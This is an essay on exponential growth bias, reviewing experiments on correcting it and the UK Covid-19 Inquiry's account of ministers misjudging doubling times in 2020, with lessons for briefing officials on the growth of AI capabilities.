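Graphs have a poor record of helping people judge exponential growth. A graphical explanation in Levy and Tasoff's survey had no effect. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, so their trouble with exponential curves does not come from a general inability to read charts.

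Paying people to be accurate doesn't help much either. Christandl and Fetchenhauer offered prizes for the best estimates, and participants spent significantly more time on the task without getting closer to the answer. In another study, raising the top reward from $15 to $75 made no difference. People who could use a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than those without them.

Part of the explanation may be that people don't know they need help. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, paid 96 students up to $25 for an accurate answer to questions about growing assets. Students earned $11.33 on average without help, so the correct answer was worth at least another $13.67. On average, they offered only $5.70 for it. By this measure, 86% were overconfident, and the least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident.

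The same students offered an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet, but using it did not significantly improve their performance. A spreadsheet can do the calculation only after the user sets it up. Officials, unlike the students, have staff who can do this for them, but an official who feels sure of the answer has little reason to ask. A briefing that includes the finished calculation avoids this problem.

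Feedback works better. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that participants became more accurate right after they received feedback and some guidance about the bias. In another experiment, participants predicted the next number in a series 100 times, seeing the correct answer after each prediction, and were very accurate. When they had to predict two steps ahead before seeing the answers, their errors grew about tenfold but remained small. Teichman and Zamir doubt that these results apply to ordinary life, where people usually predict further ahead and rarely learn the result immediately. An official who forecasts AI capability three years ahead may leave office before learning whether the forecast was right.

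Showing the increases also helps. Paul Andreassen and Stephen Kraus found that people judge growth more accurately when they see the differences between successive values next to the values themselves. For the worked example, a briefer would write 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours and put the gains of 2, 4 and 8 hours beside them. This is easy to do, and it lets readers who would otherwise assume constant gains see that the gains are growing.

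Timmers and Wagenaar suggested inverting the statistic. Population growth can be shown as square miles per person instead of people per square mile, and inflation as the liters of gasoline a dollar buys instead of the price of gasoline. The inverted series falls, and people extrapolated falling series more accurately than rising ones. For AI, the inverted statistic might be the cost of completing a fixed task.

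Experience with a particular kind of growth seems to make people somewhat better at judging it. People judge the growth of financial investments more accurately than economic growth, even when the underlying function is the same. Israelis estimated inflation more accurately than Canadians did, possibly because they had lived through hyperinflation and received feedback on it whenever they shopped.

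Studies disagree on whether education reduces the bias. Advanced students of economics and business, who had taken relevant courses, still showed it, though less than other students. Levy and Tasoff found no link with education or age, but another survey found less bias among people with higher IQs and more education. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of the research, mentions findings of the bias even among people with advanced mathematical training.

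In a field experiment in rural China, lessons on compound interest substantially increased pension savings. But a meta-analysis covering 201 estimated effects of financial education found that it may influence immediate decisions but has almost no effect in the long run. If officials are similar, a seminar on exponential growth would help more a week before a decision than a year before.

### Unwelcome conclusions about AI

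Forecasts about AI may frighten people in a way that savings accounts rarely do. In their two experiments on AI, Meikle and Bonner asked participants to picture relations between humans and AI decades from now. In one question, which the University of Kansas quotes, participants imagined that AI had become as intelligent as humans in 20 years and said how positive they felt about that future.

Some participants rejected the implications of a growth rate they had predicted themselves. AI companies' history of failed predictions can't explain this reaction, because the forecast was the participants' own. Nathan Meikle's explanation is that most people want humans to remain superior to AI and so conclude that humans will. That is plausible, but a participant could also predict fast growth in AI and honestly doubt that it would continue for decades or make AI superior to humans.

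According to Meikle, motivated reasoning is most common when the facts are ambiguous. In Meikle's example, someone with a 40 percent lifetime risk of cancer estimates it at about 20 percent because they have always been healthy. The facts about AI are similarly ambiguous. A borrower can't dispute the total owed on a loan because the contract fixes the interest rate, but an official who dislikes what a chart of AI time horizons implies can always find a reason to expect growth to slow. Some of those reasons are good, such as the gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

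## Pandemic experiments on explaining exponential growth

In March 2020, confirmed coronavirus cases in the United States doubled about every three days. Researchers who had studied exponential growth bias with questions about ponds and savings accounts could now ask about a danger that participants read about every day. They could also test, as most laboratory work had not, whether people who estimated the growth correctly wanted their government to do more about the virus.

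### Two corrections in the first wave

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes three online experiments that the psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran in the second half of that month. The participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had more than 500 participants, according to the University of Cologne's *Study suggests understanding of exponential growth helps people accept need for social distancing*.

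Some participants guessed the country's case count for each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated growth over the whole period by 45.7 percent. Conservatives' guesses rose less steeply than liberals', but conservatives also gave higher numbers for the early days, so they were not simply playing down the virus.

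In another experiment, half the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly assume the number of patients grows at a constant pace, when it "doubles and keeps doubling every three days." They guessed a steeper curve than the other half and supported social distancing more. The other half weren't told the doubling time, so we can't tell whether the warning about the mistake or the doubling time itself caused these differences.

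The last experiment avoided that problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Participants then estimated the number 15 days later, five doublings away. Half of them first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final estimates were 173 percent higher on average than the other half's, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts, so working through the doublings must have made the difference. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants in 1975 gained nothing from estimating every year, but they had to work out the growth rate themselves.

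Lammers and colleagues report only p values for the rise in support, 0.019 for the warning and 0.024 for the steps. A p value indicates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, not whether the difference is large enough to matter to a government.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the exercise with 124 German politics students in November 2020 and did report the size of the effect. All the students learned that the United States had about 25,000 cases on March 22 and 50,000 on March 25, and estimated the number for April 9. Half also got the hint that they could double the number every three days, with space to write down the steps. Students given the hint made estimates 142 percent higher than the others did, and rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on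 a 10-point scale. The hint made no significant difference to ratings of restaurant closures, mandatory masks or part-remote schooling.

A gain of 0.8 points is large for so little help, but the evidence for it is weak. With four measures tested, a common correction requires a p value below 0.0125, and Jäckle and Ettensperger's two tests on contact restrictions gave 0.037 and 0.013. Their explanation for why only one rating changed is plausible. It is obvious that fewer contacts slow a virus, but the effect of closing restaurants is less obvious, and most people already accepted masks.

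Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalyzed the American data. They suspect that 10 to 15 percent of the MTurk participants skimmed the questions or clicked at random, which would have pushed the average estimates up. But their own students, who had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for eight months, made the same kind of error as the Americans.

### Doubling times and time gained

Working through the steps takes the listener a few minutes. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tried a quicker method, describing the same growth in different words. On March 25 and 26, 2020, they asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about an imaginary country with 974 infections.

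Without countermeasures, infections in this country would grow by 26 percent a day, or double every three days, and reach about a million in 30 days. Measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would cut the growth to 9 percent a day, or a doubling every eight days. The country would then have about 13,000 infections after 30 days and would reach a million about 50 days later than without the measures.

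Each student saw either growth rates or doubling times. They then estimated, without a calculator, either how many infections the measures would prevent in 30 days or how much time the country would gain before reaching a million infections.

| Growth stated as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Cases avoided | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
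| Doubling time | Cases avoided | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily growth rate | Days gained | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| Doubling time | Days gained | 50 | 50 | 36% |

The median answer was too low by a factor of more than 100 in the top row and exactly right in the bottom row. Someone who ignored compounding would have estimated that the measures avoid about 5,000 cases (17 percent of 974, times 30 days), and the median student who saw growth rates gave an answer not much higher.

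The bottom row is easier because nobody has to calculate a large number. Going from 974 infections to a million takes ten doublings, since 974 × 2^10 = 997,376. Ten doublings take 30 days at three days each and 80 days at eight days each, so the country gains 50 days. Errors also change the answer less. A student who counted nine doublings instead of ten would underestimate the days gained by a tenth (45 instead of 50), but would underestimate the cases without the measures by half (about 499,000 instead of a million).

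So the question about time is partly just more forgiving, and a correct median doesn't mean that everyone understood. More than a third of the students in the bottom row still named too few days. The advantage of doubling times over growth rates can't be explained this way, because it also appears when the question stays the same. Asked only how many infections there would be after 30 days without countermeasures, students who saw the growth rate gave a median of 15,000, and those who saw the doubling time gave 256,000. (Doubling times don't explain themselves to everyone: the British prime minister had trouble with them that same year.)

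In *Intuition and exponential growth*, which uses the same data, Schonger and Sele found that students erred most often when they judged a change in the growth rate. Among those who saw growth rates, 65 percent underestimated the slow growth, 90 percent underestimated the fast growth, and 94 percent underestimated the benefit of moving from fast to slow growth. Officials have to judge that same benefit when they consider a policy to slow growth. Knowing about the bias didn't help much. Of the students who estimated cases from a growth rate, 83 percent thought other people's answers to the fast-growth question were too low, yet 90 percent gave answers that were too low.

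Schonger and Sele did not ask the students whether they supported the measures. The framing people understand best may be less persuasive, because 50 days may sound like a more modest return for closing the schools than 985,000 avoided infections.

### Raw numbers, feedback and ready-made forecasts

In the experiments above, all the participants who did well either knew the doubling time or could easily work it out. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures*, showed MTurk participants from 43 countries only three weekly case counts from a real but unnamed country and asked them to predict the next two. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42 percent of the growth to the fourth week and 46 percent of the growth to the fifth. Participants who saw the counts as plain numbers made smaller errors than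 those who saw them on a graph, which fits the poor record of graphs in the older experiments.

*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) compared four ways of correcting the bias, using 700 MTurk participants in India. Every participant learned that a country had 338 cases on Day 0, 1,312 on Day 5 and 4,661 on Day 10, and had to predict the count for Day 35. The figures were American, from March 2020, but the participants did not know this.

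| Help given | Average prediction for Day 35 |
|---|---|
| None | 33,325 |
| Predicting in five-day steps | 118,844 |
| Steps, with feedback in numbers | 495,668 |
| Steps, with feedback on a graph | 500,233 |
| Steps, with a range from a forecasting model | 480,460 |
| *Actual number of cases* | *556,676* |

Steps alone more than tripled the average prediction, but it was still about a fifth of the true figure. Steps had worked better in the study by Lammers and colleagues, perhaps because participants there knew that each step was one doubling.

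Feedback seems to have nearly eliminated the error, but the comparison favors feedback. Participants who received it saw the actual figure after each prediction, so by the end they knew the count for Day 30 and had to predict only five days ahead. Participants without help had to predict 25 days ahead. Officials who must commit to a policy years in advance are in a position more like that of the participants without help.

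The forecasting model is more relevant to them. Participants in that group received no actual figures after Day 10. Before each prediction, they saw a range that the researchers said had a 90 percent chance of containing the true number, and their predictions were close to the truth. They only had to trust the range, not understand exponential growth. That trust was well placed because Banerjee and Majumdar had fitted their model to cases that had already occurred, which nobody forecasting AI can do.

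The participants also received 50 cents at a time and could invest any part of it in the unnamed country's stock market. The groups that got help all invested less than the group that got none. The design may explain part of this, because the participants without help were investing for 25 days and the others for five. But those who got feedback or a forecast also invested less than those who only predicted in steps, and all of these groups were investing for five days. A better grasp of the growth therefore seems to have changed what people did with real money, though the sums were small.

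### Logarithmic charts

On an ordinary, linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so going from 0 to 2,500 takes up as much space as going from 2,500 to 5,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so going from 10 to 100 takes up as much space as going from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Epidemiologists like such charts for this reason, and newspapers printed them for general readers in 2020.

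Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of the country's death toll up to April 18, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked in which of two consecutive six-day periods the toll had risen more. About 84 percent answered correctly from the linear chart and 41 percent from the logarithmic one. For an invented infection, which nobody could have read about, the figures were about 92 and 10 percent. People who saw the logarithmic chart also made worse predictions for the following week, which tended to be too high.

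Romano and colleagues report that the chart's scale also changed policy views, in a rather odd pattern. People who saw the linear chart wanted businesses to stay closed for longer but were less supportive of closing them in the first place. I would not put much weight on this result, and a government press office shouldn't either.

In a direct comparison of the two groups, none of the policy differences reached the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. They reached it only after Romano and colleagues adjusted for participants' other answers, including how well they had read the chart. The chart itself had influenced how well they read it, and adjusting for something the chart influenced can create differences that the chart did not cause.

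In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April. A third saw a linear chart of cases, a third saw a logarithmic chart and a third saw no chart. All three groups supported the stay-at-home instructions equally. But 54 percent of respondents gave the highest possible rating, which left little room for a chart to increase support, and most had probably seen dozens of such charts already.

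Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* that people predicted growth more accurately from logarithmic charts than from linear ones. Their 122 volunteers saw 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and predicted Day 30. With a logarithmic axis, the predictions were about right for growth averaging 31 percent a day, while those from linear charts were too low. Linear charts did worst at faster growth rates when the axis ran up to 10,000, as it would if the chart also had to fit a country with a much larger outbreak. The early growth then looked almost flat.

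These results can be reconciled because the studies gave people different preparation and different tasks. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers beforehand and then asked them to extend a nearly straight line, which people do well. Romano and colleagues gave no explanation and asked about absolute increases, which a logarithmic axis compresses. An official who gets an unexplained logarithmic chart of AI time horizons could easily mistake the straight line for linear progress. Labeling the points with their values (2 hours, 4 hours, 8 hours) would make that mistake less likely.

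### Understanding, worry and behavior

None of these experiments observed whether anyone stayed home. The closest evidence comes from surveys that asked people what they did or would do. In the 43-country sample, Banerjee and colleagues found a weak link between stronger bias and less self-reported hand-washing and mask-wearing. They do not claim that the bias caused the behavior.

In *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020) looked for the same link among 991 people in Chile, 1,500 in China, 775 in Italy and 3,614 in the United States. They asked how long it would take for everyone in a city of a million people to catch the flu if one person infects two others on the first day and each infected person then infects two more per day. The researchers counted "three weeks" as correct, and between 13 percent (United States) and 22 percent (Italy) of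 respondents chose it.

That answer assumes that each person infects others on only one day. If the question is taken literally, infections triple daily and pass a million on day 13, so "two weeks" is the better choice. Even if both answers count as correct, fewer than a third of respondents in any country got it right. But the question is an unreliable test of who understands exponential growth.

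In Chile, China and Italy, respondents said how likely they were to voluntarily wear a mask, avoid crowds, keep children home from school and avoid hospitals. Podkul and colleagues conclude that understanding exponential growth was not associated with more distancing, which fits the results in Chile and Italy. In China, people who chose "three weeks" reported less distancing than those who chose "two months," by 3 to 8 percentage points. In the United States, where the survey asked about policy instead, understanding was associated with more caution. Respondents who chose "three weeks" were nearly 20 points more likely than those who chose "a year" to worry that the country would lift restrictions too quickly.

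Worry was the better predictor in most places. Italians who said they felt horrified by COVID-19 rated themselves 11 points more likely to wear a mask and 6 to 9 points more likely to take the other precautions. The pattern was weaker in China and absent in Chile. Worried Americans were much more supportive of restrictions. *Citizen Worry and Adherence in Response to Government Restrictions in Switzerland* also found that more worried people reported following the rules more closely.

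Podkul and colleagues recommend emotional appeals over lessons about growth rates. Their data can't support this recommendation, because they measured how worried people already were and did not try to make anyone more worried. A cautious temperament may make people both more anxious and more careful. The survey also doesn't contradict the experiments by Lammers and colleagues, because by late April 2020 a person could have learned from the news that the virus spread dangerously fast without being able to solve a puzzle about flu.

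An earlier American survey tested whether people could recognize exponential growth and, separately, whether they could calculate it. In *The Coronavirus Exponential*, Podkul, Vittert and colleagues (2020) found that 57 percent of respondents picked the right curve out of three for the spread of a joke that each recipient forwards to two friends. Other respondents had to calculate the spread of a disease, and nine in ten answered too low. The correct answer was ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth. Respondents who picked the right curve were not clearly more or less worried about the virus than those who didn't.

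### Which limits matter for AI

The participants were students, survey panelists and online workers, and they could approve of a lockdown without having to impose one. This weakens the results on support for lockdowns more than the results on estimates of growth, because every group that researchers tested made the same estimation error.

The researchers also measured support within minutes of the correction. This mattered little in March 2020, because governments were deciding within days. But a bill on AI can take years, and the researchers did not check a month later whether the higher estimates had lasted.

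The most serious limit in applying these experiments to AI is that participants usually knew the growth rate or could see it in the data. Officials who ask about AI will hear several rates. Suppose one adviser uses METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, another uses the recent pace of 3.6 months, and both start from two-hour tasks. An official who adds two hours per doubling time would expect 12-hour tasks after three years at the slower pace and 22-hour tasks at the faster one, and might think the advisers nearly agree. The correct answers are 71 hours and 2,048 hours. Correcting the official's arithmetic makes the choice of growth rate matter far more, but counting doublings can't show which rate is right.

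The disagreement about pace is easier to handle when the question is how long AI will take to reach a given task length. AI would reach tasks of 160 hours, about a month of work, after 44 months at the slower pace and 23 months at the faster one. An official can plan for "two to four years" more easily than for "71 to 2,048 hours." This is a reason to expect Schonger and Sele's time framing to suit AI, but the students in their experiment never had to choose between rival growth rates.

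The measure of AI capability is also contested. Official case counts missed many infections, but every confirmed case was an infected person, and people knew what that meant for hospitals. The effect of a longer AI time horizon on jobs or power grids is much less clear, so an official can calculate the doublings correctly and still find the result unimportant.

Lammers and colleagues suspect that their corrections worked where earlier ones had failed because the virus was in the news and threatened people's own families. If they are right, the same exercise may work less well for a technology whose dangers feel remote. The effect may also depend on the proposal, since the German students' support rose only for the measure that most obviously slowed the virus. A briefing on AI growth might likewise raise support more for a proposal that plainly depends on speed, such as an earlier start date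 for a law, than for one whose connection to the growth curve is harder to explain.

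## The British government and doubling times in 2020

In March 2020, British ministers faced in practice the question that researchers were putting to students and online workers. They had to decide what to close, and when, while nobody was sure how fast the virus was spreading. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, later questioned them and their advisers, and in November 2025 it published its findings on their decisions in the Module 2 report. By then, more than 7,000 documents from the time, including diaries and WhatsApp messages, had become public, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. Few other cases let outsiders see so much of what officials heard and how they interpreted it.

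### January to March 23

Some British scientists were worried within days of the first reports from China. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he became seriously concerned around January 8 (transcript, *16 October 2023*, 2023). Lott-Lavigna (2023) reports in *Jonathan Van-Tam was 'seriously concerned' by Covid threat in January 2020* that England's deputy chief medical officer was also "seriously concerned" that month. Britain confirmed its first two cases on January 31.

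On February 5, the government's emergency committee, COBR, heard that China might still contain the virus. The next day Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, told colleagues that the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, thought the virus was probably out of control and would sweep the world. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a COBR meeting until early March. The Covid Inquiry calls February a "lost month" (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*).

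By March 12 Britain had 590 reported cases and 10 deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023) includes emails from that day in which the modelers Neil Ferguson and John Edmunds and another adviser, Jeremy Farrar, expressed alarm. They wanted "much more stringent control measures," though "not necessarily now but then very soon." Two days earlier Ferguson had sent a paper to an adviser in Downing Street without copying in Vallance or the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty.

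According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by March 13 that Britain had several times more cases than previously estimated, and that merely slowing the virus risked overwhelming hospitals. On March 16 the government advised people with symptoms and their households to stay at home, and everyone to keep their distance. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on March 23.

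### The wrong doubling time

When Johnson announced the advice of March 16, he warned that cases could double every five or six days. Whitty used the same figure two days later in a paper for Johnson, extracts of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published. London had 800 intensive care beds, and patients already occupied more than 100 of them. Whitty expected the beds to be full in 15 days, because going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings of five days each.

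*UK predictions for SAGE*, a paper for the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, put the virus's doubling time at less than three days and predicted that the health service would be overwhelmed in seven or eight days. It also said that Italy, with all its restrictions in place, had only slowed the doubling time to 5.5 to 6 days. Imperial College London's Report 9, which helped persuade the government to change course in mid-March, had assumed about the same doubling time for Britain with no restrictions.

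On March 25, SAGE's modeling subgroup, SPI-M-O (2020), agreed that the doubling time was the most important epidemiological factor in how bad a worst case would be, and chose 3.3 days for planning. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one modeler estimated that the true doubling time in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. Report 9 had explored a range that included these values. The table applies each doubling time to Whitty's bed numbers.

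| Doubling time | Source of the figure | 100 patients become 800 after | Growth in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 days | Whitty's paper, March 18 | 15 to 18 days | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
| 3.7 to 4.2 days | A modeler's later estimate | 11 to 13 days | 3.2 to 3.7 times |
| 3.3 days | SPI-M-O's worst case, March 25 | 10 days | 4.4 times |
| 3 days | SAGE's estimate, March 23 | 9 days | 5 times |

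A minister who took "doubling every five days" to mean 100 more patients every five days would have expected the beds to last 35 days instead of 15. A colleague who did the arithmetic correctly would still have expected 15 days when, at a doubling time of three days, London had only nine. Linear thinking causes the larger error in days, but the wrong doubling time causes the larger error in the number of patients on day 15. The minister would have expected 400 patients by then and the colleague 800, while a three-day doubling time gives 3,200.

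Whether ministers or their advisers were late depends partly on when the advisers discovered their error. Vallance told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that SAGE had recommended the remaining measures on March 16 or 18, after its modelers saw that the doubling time had fallen to three days. *Patrick Vallance's faulty memory* (2020) disputes this, and points out that the doubling time itself had not changed. SAGE's minutes first give the shorter figure on March 23. Ministers waited five to seven days after the decisive advice if Vallance remembered correctly, but locked the country down the day they received it if the minutes are the better guide.

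### What ministers understood

Whitty told the Inquiry that in mid-March many people in government did not grasp how quickly 590 cases could become a very large number. He called this a "relatively widespread lack of understanding" rather than one person's failing, and named Cummings among those who did understand. He also insisted that the advisers had passed on the scientists' sense of urgency, and noted that the government acted four days after the emails of March 12. Whitty had his own advice to defend, so his account of other people's confusion needs support from other sources.

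Vallance kept private notes on most evenings of the pandemic as what he called a "release valve," and Volume II of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* report quotes several. After a meeting about schools on May 4, 2020, he described the prime minister, Boris Johnson, as "clearly bamboozled." On May 14 he wrote that Johnson could remember the different types of test for a session but then forgot them. On June 11 he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. On July 22 he wrote, "PM struggled with the whole concept of doubling times … just couldn't get it."

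Vallance's note is unusually direct evidence that a head of government misjudged exponential growth. It is also discouraging for people who write briefings, because the Swiss students found doubling times the easier of the two descriptions. But Vallance wrote the note in July, four months after the first lockdown. If Johnson still struggled then, after months of briefings, he probably had in March too, though the notes can't show that he delayed for this reason. He also struggled with test types and relative risk, which have nothing to do with exponential growth, so his trouble may have been with numbers in general.

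Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, said that many other ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. The Inquiry found that ministers generally didn't question scientific advice except through the chief advisers, and it found no evidence that politicians in Northern Ireland ever asked to see SAGE's papers. Ministers who didn't ask questions were unlikely to find out that the estimated doubling time of five or six days was shaky.

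### Scenarios mistaken for forecasts

The Inquiry also concluded that ministers often mistook scenarios for forecasts. A scenario answers a "what if" question, such as how many patients would need intensive care if new measures started next month. Whitty said that the advisers had never presented scenarios as forecasts.

The most troublesome kind was the *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which describes the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. Planners need one to decide how much capacity to prepare, even though the scenario may never happen. Officials knew it could mislead. The Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020) includes a warning not to interpret it as a forecast of the most likely outcome.

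Modelers drafted a series of worst-case scenarios that autumn, and at the end of October the government used them in public to help justify a second lockdown. On November 2 the Daily Mail reported that an "apocalyptic forecast" of 4,000 deaths a day could be five times too high and had already proved wrong by the time the government revealed it. Despite the earlier warning, newspapers and some politicians then attacked the modelers for failed predictions they had never made. Ferguson told the Inquiry that critics had cast them as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers."

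A lockdown removes the condition that such a scenario depends on, so nobody should expect the deaths to follow. The Mail's other complaint is harder to dismiss, because readers are right to ask why a government is showing them a scenario that has already diverged from the actual figures. The government used a number meant for planning to persuade, and the modelers lost credibility for a choice they had not made. Anyone who publishes an AI scenario runs the same risk. People already check the revenue figures in the AI 2027 scenario against those of real companies.

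Labels may also fail because officials want a single prediction. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's advisory group, said that stressing uncertainty went against the usual style of government advice, "where a single best prediction is often preferred." A minister who is used to receiving one number will tend to take one from a scenario too.

### Other reasons for the delay

The advisers understood exponential growth, but they too were late to recommend a change. According to a summary by the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by March 12, but the experts did not advise changing course because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic, an approach the Inquiry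 calls wrong.

Poor data explain much of the officials' ignorance. Britain could test few people, so its case counts missed most infections. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* also mentions "misleading assurances" from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. Officials faced a version of the Collingridge dilemma within a single month, and waiting for better evidence would not have solved it. One paper among the Inquiry's documents warned that reliable data on the first measures would take two to three weeks, by which time hospitals would probably be under significant pressure.

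The way SAGE worked may have delayed the response by further days. It merged a range of views into a consensus, and the modeler who later estimated the doubling time described SAGE and SPI-M-O as conservative in requiring comparable estimates. This rule protects ministers from one team's mistake, but an epidemic that doubles every three days will double again while scientists spend three days reconciling estimates. Because SAGE gave ministers a consensus, they also didn't see how far the most worried scientists were from the rest. Ministers passed this false unanimity on to the public, using some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences held between March 17 and April 17.

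Some of the delay was deliberate. Whitty warned in public on March 9 that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early. One of the March 12 emails contains a complaint about "an obsession with not getting an autumn/winter epidemic." Some feared that such an epidemic would follow if Britain suppressed the virus in spring. An official who holds either view may correctly calculate how fast cases will rise and still want to wait.

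The second wave is a better test of whether ministers understood doubling times, because by then testing had improved and they had lived through the first wave. The UK government imposed weak restrictions in England in autumn 2020 despite warnings. The Welsh government was told on October 5 that it needed to do more but waited until October 23. Northern Ireland's advisers asked for six weeks of restrictions, and its divided executive agreed to four. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown. These governments drew on much of the same science, so their responses probably differed more because of politics than because of how well ministers understood doubling times.

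Misjudged growth therefore looks like a partial cause. In early March, even if Downing Street had done the arithmetic better, it would have been using case counts that were far too low and an estimated doubling time that was too long. In the autumn, officials with better arithmetic would still have had to persuade ministers who were reluctant to close the country again.

### The cost of a week

Hallett's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to July 1 by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The estimate compares the actual number of deaths with the number in a modeled epidemic where the mandatory lockdown starts on or just after March 16.

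Doubling times offer a rough check on the 48 percent estimate. If deaths are proportional to infections on the day the lockdown starts, a reduction of that size means infections roughly doubled during the week of delay. If they had doubled every three to four days, they would have grown three- to fivefold, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented 70 to 80 percent of deaths. The estimate therefore seems to allow for some slowing after March 16, as people followed the new advice or became more careful on their own.

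Estimates of how much earlier action would have helped vary a lot. Teichman and Zamir cite one American study in which acting a week earlier would have prevented 49 percent of deaths up to May 3, close to the British figure. They also cite a simulation of New York City in which distancing a week earlier reduces cases by the end of May from about 203,000 to 41,000, and distancing a week later raises them to 1.4 million.

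Skeptics of lockdowns argue that infections were already falling before March 23 because people had changed their behavior. If so, an earlier legal order would have saved fewer lives. Epidemic models are weak on this point because they usually hold behavior constant unless a government measure changes it, and Edmunds himself calls them "relatively crude tools." The Inquiry thinks earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It rejects the stronger criticism that governments should not have locked down at all, because by March 23 they had clear advice that the health service could not cope otherwise.

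Hallett worded the estimate carefully, saying that the delay "may have cost lives." Within hours, BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* presented this scenario about the past as fact, reporting that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths."

### Explainers, secondees and training

SPI-M-O worked hard to make its models understood, including by writing explainers on epidemiological concepts for ministers. Angela McLean, who became its co-chair on March 27, 2020, briefed journalists and tried to build closer relations between modelers and the government. From January 2021 she often attended meetings of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce to answer questions, and she arranged for two modelers to join it part-time.

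The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that ministers' understanding remained deficient throughout the pandemic. But nobody tested ministers before and after they received help with the science, and much of that help came late. McLean began attending regularly only after the second lockdown, and one of the main explainers appeared in October 2021. Governments were handling growth better by 2021, when all four UK governments delayed their planned relaxations in response to the Delta variant, allowing more time for vaccinations. The Inquiry credits this to learning, though ministers may have learned as much from three waves of infection as from any explainer.

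The Inquiry proposes a short training module on core scientific and modeling concepts for decision-makers and officials, including those who handle communications. Governments would prepare it in advance and deliver it at the start of the next emergency. That timing fits research showing that the effects of financial education fade. It suits AI less well, because AI policy has no obvious starting point at which to deliver the training. The Inquiry also wants officials to tell advisory groups how their advice was used. One Welsh adviser said the main sign that a piece of work was finished was that the questions stopped.

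The UK Government's response (2026), published on March 25, broadly agrees with the Inquiry and describes new crisis procedures, a revised register of experts and a large pandemic exercise. But it concentrates on the report's 19 formal recommendations, which do not include the training module. The government passed the report's other findings to policy teams "for consideration."

### Procedures in place of intuition

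Teichman and Zamir argue that policymakers share the public's exponential growth bias, and that even policymakers without the bias may answer to voters who have it. They therefore expect governments to respond late to anything that grows exponentially, and want institutions that replace politicians' intuitions with evidence, mathematical models and decision-support software. They concede that nearly all the experiments tested individuals outside government. One exception is the 1970s research, whose subjects included members of a Pennsylvania legislative committee on conservation.

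They use Britain as an example of such a procedure because Report 9 helped turn the government towards a lockdown in March 2020. They also compare April 2020 forecasts of how many people in Britain would catch the virus by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 4 million and the median lay forecast was 250,000, while the eventual figure was about 6.4 million. The expert forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6 and the lay forecast by a factor of 25, which is a strong argument for asking experts.

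SPI-M-O compared the work of several leading modeling teams before SAGE advised ministers, but in mid-March 2020 this process still produced a doubling time of five or six days. A model compounds whatever growth rate its users put in. Teichman and Zamir acknowledge that small differences between models can produce very different predictions, but they say less about how a procedure should handle a number that is changing or uncertain. It would have helped to show ministers how fast beds would fill with a doubling time of three days as well as five, even before the modelers agreed on which was right.

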